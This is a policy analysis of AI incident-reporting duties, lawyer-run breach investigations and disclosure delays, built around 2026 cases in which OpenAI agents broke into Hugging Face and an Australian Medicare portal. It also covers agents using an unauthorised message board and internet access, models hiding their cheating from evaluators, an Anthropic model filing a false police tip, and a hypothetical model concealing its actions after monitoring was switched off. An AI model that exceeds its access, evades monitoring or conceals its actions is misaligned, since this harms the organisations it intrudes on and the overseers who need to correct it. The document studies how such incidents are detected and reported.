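The EU AI Act and the California, New York and Illinois laws put the duty to report incidents, and the fines, on the provider or developer. None of them appears to make an executive or employee liable simply for reporting late. China's amended Cybersecurity Law has a new article on AI development, as the Library of Congress' *China* (2026) notes, but the personal penalties for late reports come from its cyber-incident rules.

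Older laws can still make individuals liable for late reports about AI. If an AI tool that reads chest scans is a medical device, an American manager who fails to file a required report about blood clots it missed risks the same charge as Yabe. If an AI-controlled heater is a consumer product, an executive who deliberately fails to report fires risks the same charge as Chu and Loh. In China, an AI company's staff could face penalties if one of its models damaged the company's own network or data and late reporting caused significant harm.

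The gap is widest when a frontier model escapes its developer's control. Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's servers during a test, and an executive hides it. Obstruction charges like Sullivan's would require a pending federal proceeding, and there may not be one. Misprision would require a felony, but US computer crime law requires intentional access. If no human intended the break-in, it's doubtful that anyone committed a felony for the executive to conceal. This would be different if human hackers had stolen the model's weights, because their break-in would be a crime like the one at Uber.

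Legislators who wanted to close this gap would have to decide whom to hold responsible. In the earlier example of a deceptive model, the engineer read the logs on 4 March and the committee reached its conclusion on 25 March, after New York's strict due date of 7 March. Suppose the engineer had passed the logs to the committee that same day, 4 March. Under a test like the one in US product safety law, a committee chair who knew the report was due and told staff to wait would be liable, but the engineer wouldn't. Under Park's test, the head of safety could be liable even if she first saw the logs on 20 March, provided she had the authority to get them sooner. China's phrase "responsible persons" could cover any of the three.

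The product safety test seems the safest starting point, because it covers deliberate silence but not an engineer's false alarm or a manager's honest mistake. On its own, however, it would let managers escape liability by arranging not to know about incidents. A developer could reduce that risk by naming one person to receive every suspected incident and letting that person report without the chief executive's approval. Drug companies in the EU have to make a similar appointment, naming someone responsible for their safety systems.

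## Investigations kept off the record

A manager who could be punished for a late or false report has a reason to let lawyers run the investigation. So does the company, because customers can use written findings to sue it and regulators can use them to fine it. Lawyers can often keep such findings confidential. When they doubt they can, they may tell investigators to write nothing down. An authority may then receive a report on time but never see a written account of what went wrong. The best evidence on this practice comes from data breaches.

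### How an inquiry leaves the record

In an ordinary investigation, engineers or a security firm examine the logs, write a report on the cause and send it to the people who have to fix the fault. When lawyers are in charge, they may change the process in four ways:

1. An outside law firm hires the technical investigators, who then answer to the lawyers.
2. The lawyers limit important discussions to a few decision makers. Engineers supply information and then leave the call.
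3. The investigators give their findings by phone or on a few bare slides.
4. Nobody writes a final report, or the lawyers write a summary of their own.

Lawyers rely on two US legal protections, explained in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023). Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, including those with experts the lawyer needs to give that advice. Work-product protection covers material that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. An opponent can sometimes overcome work-product protection by showing a substantial need for the material and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere.

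Neither protection covers the underlying facts. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the customer's lawyers can demand the log of the deletion, but perhaps not an expert's explanation of why it happened. A company also can't protect a routine business document just by sending it through a lawyer. Breach investigations are hard to classify because the company needs the same findings to defend itself in court and to repair its systems.

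### Why courts ordered companies to hand over reports

In July 2019, the bank Capital One discovered that a hacker had stolen data on 100 million customers. It hired the law firm Debevoise, which brought in the security firm Mandiant to investigate under its direction. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report. In June 2020, a judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over (*In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*).

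The court asked whether Mandiant would have written essentially the same report without the prospect of a lawsuit, and Capital One couldn't show that it would not have. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for the same services, and it first paid for the work from a budget for "business critical" expenses. The report also went to about 50 employees, the board, four regulators and the bank's accountant, which suggested that the bank needed it for more than its legal defence.

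Two more American companies lost similar disputes in 2021. One was the law firm Clark Hill, which said it had run two investigations of a cyberattack, one for business purposes and one for its lawyers. According to the law firm WSGR, the court found no business report comparable to the one Clark Hill wanted to withhold. That report contained pages of advice on improving security, and Clark Hill had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI.

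The other company was Rutter's, a convenience store chain. Its contract with the investigators suggested that its lawyers didn't yet know whether a breach had happened, so the court doubted that they were preparing for a lawsuit. The investigators had also worked alongside Rutter's IT staff and given the report directly to the company.

Courts sometimes let companies keep these reports confidential. The retailer Target protected a report on its 2013 breach because it had run a separate investigation for its lawyers. *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2022) describes how the hotel chain Marriott succeeded in 2021 even though its investigator, IBM, had worked for it before the breach. A company that commissions a report therefore can't be sure whether a court will protect the report.

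Australian courts ask whether legal advice or litigation was the dominant purpose of a report. The telecoms company Optus failed that test after a 2022 cyberattack that may have exposed the data of up to 9.5 million customers. Beach (2023), in *Robertson v Singtel Optus Pty Ltd*, accepted that Optus wanted the consulting firm Deloitte's report partly for legal advice. But the company had announced that its chief executive recommended the review and that it would help prevent another attack, without mentioning legal advice. Deloitte also started work before any outside lawyer had engaged it. An appeal court upheld the decision in 2024. According to Maher, Burns and Franchina (2024), in *Optus class action privilege claims rejected*, the court held that the general counsel's evidence wasn't enough when the company's own documents showed other purposes.

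After its breach in October 2022, the health insurer Medibank worded its engagement letter more carefully, stating that Deloitte's dominant purpose was to assist the company's lawyers. But Medibank had told investors that it would commission a review to learn from the attack, and it had let the financial regulator suggest changes to the scope, including questions about the root cause. In March 2025 a judge rejected its claim of legal privilege over three wide-ranging Deloitte reports, although Allens' *Mixed results in Medibank class action on privilege claims over investigation reports* (2025) notes that other parts of the ruling favoured Medibank. In March 2026 Wigney, Lee and Hespe refused to let the company appeal in *Medibank Private Limited v McClure*.

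Even these defeats didn't make the reports public. Under an agreed confidentiality regime, Medibank has to give its reports to the customers suing it, according to Medibank's *2022 cybercrime event*. Capital One handed over its report under a similar protective order. The Medibank dispute also lasted until almost three and a half years after the breach was discovered, so an outside researcher would have gained little from waiting for the courts.

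The rulings discourage companies from making reports useful. Sharing a report with engineers, discussing its scope with a regulator and including advice on repairs can all count against a claim of privilege. A company can respond by sharing less and leaving out the advice, or by not having a report written, since no court can order it to hand over a report that doesn't exist.

### What lawyers and investigators told researchers

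Schwarcz and colleagues studied how these rules affect breach investigations in practice. Between 2020 and 2022 they held 69 video interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. To find lawyers, they first contacted all ten law firms that appeared on more than two of 24 publicly available insurance panels, which are lists of firms an insurer has approved to help its customers. They also approached well-known security and law firms, and people whom earlier interviewees recommended.

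None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. The lawyers most likely to discourage reports specialised in breaches and got much of their work from insurers. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

Several lawyers said they would be unlikely to request a written report if the company had very poor security, had responded badly or was likely to be sued. They were more willing to request one if the attack had succeeded despite strong defences. An auditor who relied on written reports would therefore see too many well-run companies and too few of the failures that other companies could learn most from.

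Lawyers also influence the reports that investigators do write. One former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable. The lawyers were reasonably concerned about early theories, which often turn out to be wrong. In one case, a chief executive concluded that hackers had got in through the IT director's computer, but timestamps showed that they had started the attack before compromising that computer.

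Several lawyers particularly wanted to keep recommendations out of writing. One worried about a client making only three of the nine improvements listed in a report, then suffering another attack that one of the other six would have stopped. Lawyers also complained that some recommendations were little more than advertisements for the security firm's other services.

Many lawyers thought giving the advice orally was enough, but investigators disagreed. An employee who hears the advice may leave before the work is finished, and some advice is too detailed for a phone call. One investigator gave the example of 7,000 network addresses that a client might need to block. Without a written recommendation, IT staff also find it harder to persuade managers to pay for repairs.

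The interviews show that these practices exist, but not how common they are. Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their sample is heavily weighted toward firms that work with insurers, and they didn't interview companies' own general counsels. The 5% figure is one person's estimate from his own cases. The interviewees also had commercial interests, since security firms can charge for reports and breach lawyers benefit if clients think confidentiality is essential. The researchers didn't record the interviews because recording made people uncomfortable, but they took detailed notes and sent all participants a summary to check.

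The evidence that the court rulings led to fewer written reports also comes mostly from lawyers' accounts. One lawyer said that about 75% of his cases had produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at least 75% now did not. Dissent (2025), in *Privilege Under Pressure*, summarises later guidance from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, which advises companies to save substantive updates for phone calls where possible. But lawyers already preferred oral reports in other kinds of internal investigation, so the rulings probably strengthened an existing habit.

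In the Capital One case, the bank argued that the ruling would encourage companies to hire unfamiliar investigators, who would know less about their systems. The judge answered that companies could protect their legal work by using separate contracts, investigators or teams. The lawyers in the interviews rejected separate investigations as too expensive and unnecessary, and many found it simpler to leave out the report.

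### What regulators and auditors receive

Lawyers' willingness to share information depended on who was asking. One law firm never gave regulators documents and instead offered to answer their questions orally. A lawyer at another firm always complied with SEC requests because his client had to deal with the agency on other matters. Many lawyers thought it wasn't worth cooperating with the FTC because they believed it either lacked the staff to bring a case or would punish a company regardless of its cooperation.

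One regulator could usually arrange a call with a company's lawyers and often insisted that the company's IT staff join. It rarely got a written report, but often didn't need one to decide whether the company had broken the law. A state insurance regulator could usually compel insurers to share information by threatening their licences. The lack of written reports may therefore hinder learning from breaches more than enforcement. An official can establish one violation by asking the right people, but can't easily compare the causes of fifty breaches from notes of phone calls.

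Sharing between agencies can also make companies more cautious. One lawyer said that the FTC often asked for anything a company had given to another government body. A company that sent the FBI a detailed document might then have to give it to the FTC too. Most lawyers were willing to brief the police orally.

External auditors often asked for documents about a breach, including any final report, and lawyers were more likely to refuse auditors than to refuse other outsiders. US courts disagree about whether showing a document to an auditor gives up its legal protection. Some lawyers cited auditors' requests as a reason not to produce a report.

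One lawyer described an auditor who asked whether hackers had compromised the system that held a company's financial records. The lawyer said no and gave no evidence. The answer may well have been true, but the auditor couldn't check it. An evaluator contracted to test an AI model would face the same problem if the developer's lawyer said that an incident hadn't affected the model.

Payment card industry rules require a certified investigator to examine breaches of card data and share the findings with the industry's standards council. Companies accept this requirement in their contracts, so they can't avoid it by having their lawyers run the investigation. An evaluator of AI models could ask for a similar clause before agreeing to work with a developer.

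### The law-firm review of OpenAI's leadership crisis

OpenAI's best-known law firm review concerned its governance. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. The new board then hired WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 the company announced that the firm had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the announcement, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety.

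OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings, but no report by the firm. The summary doesn't make clear whether the firm wrote a full report or briefed the board orally. Either way, outsiders couldn't compare the conclusions with the evidence. The review shows that an AI company can announce the result of a large inquiry without publishing the findings in full, though it didn't investigate a model failure and so doesn't show how OpenAI handles those.

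### What a short deadline adds

Schwarcz and colleagues' findings suggest how a short reporting deadline could interact with unwritten investigations, though their study didn't cover deadlines. A company facing a 72-hour limit has to file before its investigators know what happened. Its lawyers may worry that a mistaken guess in the first notice will be cited in a lawsuit, so they keep the notice short. If investigators later report their findings only orally, that notice may be the company's fullest written account.

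In the earlier example of a deceptive AI model, an engineer read the logs on 4 March 2027, and the report required by New York was due on 7 March under the strict reading. Suppose the developer files on time and briefly describes how the model hid its actions. On 10 March the developer's lawyers hire outside investigators. On 2 April the investigators tell the lawyers, by phone and with no written record, that a manager had switched off part of the monitoring in January to save money.

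The notice was on time and accurate, but it didn't mention the manager's decision. An auditor who visits in November can read the notice and ask for the logs, since privilege doesn't protect facts. But the auditor would have to repeat much of the investigation to learn why the monitoring failed. If the developer had deleted the logs, the auditor would depend on what people remembered and were willing to say.

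Putting lawyers in charge can also use up part of the time allowed. Drafting the contract between the company, its lawyers and the investigators sometimes delays the response to an attack, and new investigators have to learn how the company's systems work. One investigator warned that short-lived evidence could disappear while questions passed through the lawyers.

A duty to submit a written account of the cause, like the one in NIS2, would probably help more than a longer deadline. With 15 days instead of three, the developer could still send a short notice and keep the later findings oral.

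There is a little evidence that requiring companies to document an investigation's findings works. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that the GDPR and US health privacy law often require this, so his firm writes a separate report and keeps the privileged one confidential. Lawyers still decide much of what goes into the separate report, but an authority can question it and compare it with the logs.

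### Ways to get the findings in writing

Lawmakers could protect companies that write down their findings, or require companies to hand over evidence whether or not they write a report. The table compares four approaches.

| Approach | What it protects | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege for breach responses, with compulsory disclosure (proposed) | Records of the company's response, whoever writes them | Specified evidence and analysis |
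| CIRCIA (reporting duty not yet in force) | The company's report to CISA | A confidential report for the government |
| US aviation's voluntary system | The person who reports | Anonymised accounts of what went wrong |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Evidence of the cause | A system that the provider hasn't altered before telling the authority |

Schwarcz and colleagues propose the first approach. Companies currently have to involve lawyers to get legal privilege. Under the proposal, the breach itself would trigger the privilege, so engineers could write to each other freely and a technical expert could run the investigation. The company could also share its report with an insurer, regulator or auditor without losing the privilege. A further rule could stop opponents from using a company's repairs as proof that its earlier security was inadequate. US courts already have a similar rule for repairs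 after accidents.

On its own, this privilege would make it harder to hold careless companies accountable. Schwarcz and colleagues would therefore combine it with compulsory disclosure. The simplest version would extend CIRCIA's reporting duty to all severe cyber incidents, but the company would still choose what evidence to collect, and the rest would be lost. A more ambitious version would require independent providers or automated tools to preserve server logs, copies of disks and other evidence, which people suing the company could then obtain.

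The privilege wouldn't cover security tests before a breach. Courts rarely protect the results of those tests, yet most interviewees thought companies ran them anyway because preventing attacks was worth the legal risk. This is some evidence against the economic models' prediction that companies will avoid looking for faults if outsiders may see the results. The written results can still suffer, as when one lawyer told testers to leave an alarming report in draft.

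CIRCIA offers narrower protection. Filing a report wouldn't waive privilege, and opponents couldn't use the report, or drafts the company made only to prepare it, in court. Regulators generally couldn't punish a company using information they got solely from its report. But opponents could still demand logs and other existing records. Schwarcz and colleagues object that the law protects the sharing of information but does little to make companies create it. The law also doesn't help private auditors, because it covers only reports to the government.

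Aviation's confidential reporting system protects individuals, so an engineer whose company had told her to write nothing could still describe the failure. A similar system would be harder to set up for frontier AI, because there are so few developers that readers might identify the company even with its name removed. An auditor also couldn't use an anonymous account to find the matching logs.

The AI Act's rule against altering a system too early preserves evidence, but an authority also needs records from the time of the incident to work out why the system failed. An AI reporting law could require developers to keep and hand over the model version, the agent's logs, the monitoring settings and a list of recent changes to them. In the New York example, the authority would have found the January decision through that list, even if the lawyers had kept all their advice confidential.

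## AI incidents from event to disclosure

After its AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI hired outside lawyers, and security experts to assist them. Companies often use this arrangement to keep findings confidential, but OpenAI published a 38-page technical report that dates many events to the minute. Australia's government has released similarly detailed records about an intrusion into a Medicare website. These records make it possible to measure the detection, reporting and publication delays separately for both incidents. For most other AI incidents of 2026, at least one of the necessary dates is missing.

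### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an internal model that it didn't plan to release. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that one task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. While looking for the answer, the model gained access to non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

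In November a minister tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Most of the dates below come from those documents, as summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The last two come from Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). All dates are in Australian time.

- **19 June, 4 to 5 a.m.:** The agent gets into the portal. (Some reports say 18 June, because it was still the previous day in the US.)
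- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally.
- **10 September, 2.42 a.m.:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.
- **11 September, 2.12 p.m.:** The agency's security staff find the email.
- **15 September:** They confirm that the portal has a security flaw.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office learns of the incident.
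- **22 September:** OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing.
- **24 September:** The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public.

The detection delay was 54 days, the reporting delay 29 and the publication delay 14. The table shows what would have happened if a reporting deadline had run from 12 August and the government had taken as long to announce the incident as it did.

| | What happened | 72-hour limit | 15-day limit |
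|---|---|---|---|
| Event to internal documentation | 54 days | 54 days | 54 days |
| Documentation to notice | 29 days | 3 days | 15 days |
| Notice to public announcement | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Total | 97 days | 71 days | 83 days |

A 72-hour limit would have shortened the delay by 26 days and a 15-day limit by 14 days, but neither would have shortened the first 54 days, which were more than half of the total. OpenAI found the Medicare incident only because the Hugging Face intrusion led it to review its earlier training and testing, and it might otherwise have found the incident much later.

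OpenAI may have detected the incident somewhat earlier than 12 August, since the documents show only that it had recorded the incident by then. If an employee had recognised it on 5 August, the detection delay would shrink to 47 days and the reporting delay would grow to 36. A 72-hour limit would then have cut the reporting delay by 33 days. An auditor would need OpenAI's internal messages to establish the actual date.

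### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained the 29-day delay at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" before contacting the organisations affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He added that OpenAI had learned it was better to share partial information. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company had already apologised for the intrusion and its response.

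Kwon was answering critics, so his account may be flattering, but it describes a problem that staged reports are meant to solve. Under a rule that accepted an incomplete first notice, OpenAI could have told Services Australia in August that an agent had entered the portal and that the company was still working out what the agent had done.

The extra time didn't make the notice reliable either. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (such as passwords and access keys). But in the later statement, which Gibson reproduces, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have learned more in the meantime, or the two statements may refer to different credentials. A notice on 15 August that listed credential access as unknown would have come 26 days earlier and been less misleading.

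A deadline that started when the company determined what had happened might not have helped. If OpenAI had said it determined this only on 9 September, its email the next day would have met even a 24-hour limit.

### The government's own delay

OpenAI sent its email to an address that Services Australia provides for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The agency checked that inbox once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone there dealt with the message. Albanese said both the way OpenAI had notified the government and the time it had taken were unacceptable.

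However, officials didn't inform the prime minister's office until 19 September, nine days after the email. The National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute, which might have been able to help, also waited nine days to be told. OpenAI had offered in its email to brief the agency's security staff, but officials weren't confident that they knew what the agent had done until the briefing on 22 September.

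A shorter deadline would not have shortened this part of the delay. Three days after 12 August was a Saturday, and a notice sent to the same inbox that day might have waited until Monday. A reporting law also needs to name a recipient who reads reports at all hours and knows whom to tell next. Kwon similarly said that OpenAI should use the right channels so that several parts of a government hear of an incident.

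The messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. Once a company has reported an incident, the delay before publication can depend as much on the recipient as on the company. Officials had a good reason to wait a few days, because announcing an unrepaired flaw could have attracted other intruders. They have since closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems.

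Services Australia hadn't noticed the intrusion in the 83 days before the email, and Kwon agreed that it might never have been discovered without it. The government is now considering whether OpenAI broke the law. Another developer in the same position might conclude that staying silent is safer. Coors, for example, could have avoided a penalty demand by not disclosing its own pollution review. But OpenAI's relations with the government improved after it began to cooperate. Albanese said the company had been constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

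The same review found activity at other Australian bodies, and OpenAI named four in all (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). Some of this activity would not meet a typical reporting threshold. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents failed to get past access controls, and the data they downloaded appear to have been public already. OpenAI wasn't sure whether the information its agents retrieved from Victoria's health department should have been accessible. A law that covered only successful break-ins would clearly have applied to the Medicare incident, but perhaps to none of the others.

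Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told an inquiry that they would welcome it.

### Hugging Face and the earlier warnings

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion far more quickly. Its agents compromised parts of the platform's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, which did not yet know that its agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected its own data.

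On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. On 20 July the company found evidence that linked its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public. The detection delay, counted from the start of the compromise, was 8 days, and the reporting and publication delays were 1 day each. A 72-hour limit counted from detection wouldn't have changed these dates, because OpenAI had told both Hugging Face and the public by then.

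Based on the economic models, OpenAI may have been so much faster here than in the Medicare case partly because silence was unlikely to work for long. Hugging Face was already investigating and had found traces that pointed to OpenAI's systems. The situation was also more urgent, because agents were still active inside OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was dealing by September with an old intrusion that the victim hadn't noticed, along with many other findings from the same review. Two incidents aren't enough to show which of these differences mattered most.

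But OpenAI's staff had seen related warning signs well before the Hugging Face intrusion:

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents accessing the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop.
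- **5 July:** After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal server. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

The table shows when a report would have been due if the reporting period had started on any of these dates or on either of the two later ones.

| Start of the clock | What OpenAI's staff knew | Due under a 72-hour limit | Due under a 15-day limit |
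|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents had unauthorised internet access | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June | An evaluation was causing suspicious activity | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July | An internal server was compromised | 8 July | 20 July |
| 19 July | Agents were behaving unexpectedly again | 22 July | 3 August |
| 20 July | Agents were probably involved at Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

OpenAI can't have been aware of the Hugging Face intrusion on the first three dates, because it hadn't happened yet. Those dates matter only if the law makes the earlier events reportable in their own right. For the intrusion itself, the usual triggers give nearly the same answer:

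- **First awareness:** 20 July is the natural date. A strict regulator might argue for 19 July, when OpenAI learned that its agents were misbehaving but not that they had harmed anyone else.
- **Reasonable belief:** 20 July, when OpenAI's evidence matched what Hugging Face had found.
- **Awareness that its model was involved**, the trigger in the EU's Code of Practice: also 20 July, which would make a report on a serious cybersecurity breach due by 25 July.
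- **Determination:** 20 July at the earliest. OpenAI says that it determined that day that the activity was "likely related" to the compromise. A less cooperative company could have said that it determined nothing until it had reconstructed everything its agents did, which took weeks.

Changing the threshold would have mattered much more than changing the trigger. If developers had to report agents that escape their controls without hurting anyone, as Arnold and Llerena propose, the reporting period could have begun 55 days earlier, in late May. A report due on 29 May would have reached an authority six weeks before agents compromised Hugging Face and three weeks before the Medicare intrusion. The authority might have asked OpenAI to tighten its controls, but it might also have received a vague notice about a test environment and done nothing.

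Even with a lower threshold, someone at OpenAI would have had to recognise that the events were reportable. The staff who decided on 27 June that an evaluation could continue would probably also have decided not to report it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the significance of the agents' communications in early July, although another team had seen some of those messages in May. A law would have to specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. If any employee's knowledge is enough, the deadline can pass before the people who file reports have heard of the event. Counting only senior managers' knowledge gives a company less reason to tell them bad news quickly.

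OpenAI now plans to define which kinds of misbehaviour staff must escalate and who decides whether to notify the organisations affected. It already had a quick process for reporting ordinary software flaws. On 6 July, a day after discovering the compromised server, OpenAI told JFrog, which develops the server software, about the flaw that OpenAI's agents had used. Its email to Services Australia also described a "security vulnerability", although by then OpenAI knew that one of its own models had exploited it. OpenAI may have sent the email to a tip-off inbox instead of a senior official partly because it treated the incident as a software flaw.

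The full technical report also contains facts that a first notice couldn't have included. Arnold and Llerena had to leave open whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. By reviewing records of its models' reasoning and actions, OpenAI has since found that the models sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the evaluator. A deadline measured in hours would not have left time for that review.

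### What the EU's AI Office received

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, although it's disputed whether the AI Act required the report. The US Congress had to ask OpenAI for information, and by 2 September it had received only a partial answer to its 23 questions, according to The Next Web (2026).

OpenAI didn't file a formal report on another incident, involving RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers published an account on 11 September saying that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. A week later, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had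 received no formal report (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

The public therefore heard about RubyGems at least 103 days after the event. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when its staff first learned of the activity, so they can't tell how much of that delay was due to late detection. If staff learned of it from the researchers in September, a reporting deadline would not have changed when the public found out. If they had known since June, the AI Office could have heard three months earlier, provided the incident was reportable. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, since it reported the gravest of its known incidents but not this one.

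Euractiv also wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported its agents' takeover of the German wiki, which conflicts with TNW's account of a filing. The two accounts can both be right if OpenAI filed after Euractiv gathered its information. Without a filing date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported the takeover promptly or only after the press had found it.

In September the Commission began to warn developers more openly. On the 11th, a spokesman said it was "high time" for them to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports.

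So far the AI Office has mainly requested information from developers. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most capable models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October she said they also covered outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. She didn't name the companies.

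Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. According to Constantin's summary in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient. Anthropic was involved because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

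The Commission has confirmed that it sent requests for information, but it doesn't appear to have announced a formal investigation of either company. A request for information is not a formal investigation, in which an authority opens a case against a particular company over a suspected breach of the law. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, notes that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Euronews wrote that the EU "is investigating" the two companies, and Fischer and Presta wrote that the AI Office had "opened an investigation". Both descriptions are fair in the everyday sense that an authority is asking questions about an incident.

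The AI Office's requests for information may be more useful to its auditors than the original incident report, because the office can ask about things the company left out, such as when an employee first noticed a problem. The office has also opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints, and for companies that build products on other developers' models. Any of these could reveal an incident that the developer hasn't noticed or reported.

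### Incidents that came out months later

On 16 September OpenAI published its own framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing unintended behaviour by its models. It had promised the framework after the German wiki incident, which it confirmed only when Reuters reported it. According to Nolan (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that staff had known about the agents' activity on the wiki for weeks. OpenAI argued that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, although The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed the EU's Code of Practice.

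By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data, and OpenAI rated two of them "critical" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). It did not discover or disclose those two until months after they happened. OpenAI found the cases by searching old records, so the number of cases partly reflects how thoroughly it searched. Becton Dickinson said its late device reports also came from a search of old records.

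OpenAI said its search was costing more than $500,000 a day, with its models reviewing about 50 petabytes of data on around 7,000 specialised processors. Two days of the search cost as much as California's maximum fine for failing to report a critical safety incident. Avoiding that fine couldn't justify the expense, so OpenAI must have had other reasons for the search, such as repairing its reputation or preventing the next incident.

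By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of cybersecurity incidents involving its agents, several times the number of cases it had published by mid-October. One case can affect many organisations, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Researchers couldn't tell from the published cases how many of the notified organisations they covered.

Similar discoveries have come from Anthropic's records. In July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, so the police had little reason to investigate its source. They later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the case publicly on 9 October, in a wider account of its models' unintended actions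 on real websites.

The two months include both the time to detect and the time to report, so it is hard to judge what a deadline would have changed. If Anthropic took 58 days to find the tip and two more to tell the police, a 72-hour limit would not have made the report any earlier. If it found the tip after 10 days and then waited 50, the same limit would have made the report 47 days earlier.

Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and Google waited nearly two months to say so publicly. According to Fischer and Presta, it did so only because The Wall Street Journal had asked for comment.

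These cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and they aren't a random sample. Most are known because a company searched its records and chose to publish what it found. Journalists or independent researchers exposed some of the others, but they could find only incidents that left traces outside the company. Most of the internal dates also come from the companies. The Medicare case is a partial exception because the government's messages confirm when OpenAI's notice arrived, but not when OpenAI first knew of the incident.

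The known cases also probably understate the average detection delay, because they exclude incidents that no one has found yet. If an agent broke into a website on 30 June and OpenAI still hadn't noticed by 5 December, the detection delay had already reached 158 days, almost three times as long as in the Medicare case.

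## What outside investigators could see and publish

In July 2026 OpenAI let three outside researchers examine records of the Hugging Face intrusion: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research. They learned a great deal about what the agents did. But they weren't allowed to investigate OpenAI's response, so they couldn't establish when its staff first knew of the problem, which an authority needs to know to decide whether a report was late.

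### The terms of the Hugging Face inquiry

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in detail. The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, nine days after the company linked its agents to the intrusion. They spent two days at OpenAI's offices. The company invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days, and they published their findings on 26 August.

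OpenAI set the scope as 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access that day to the internal server that agents later used to pass messages. The researchers couldn't check that claim, and almost all the material they saw dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the unauthorised message boards the agents used in May and the damage the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

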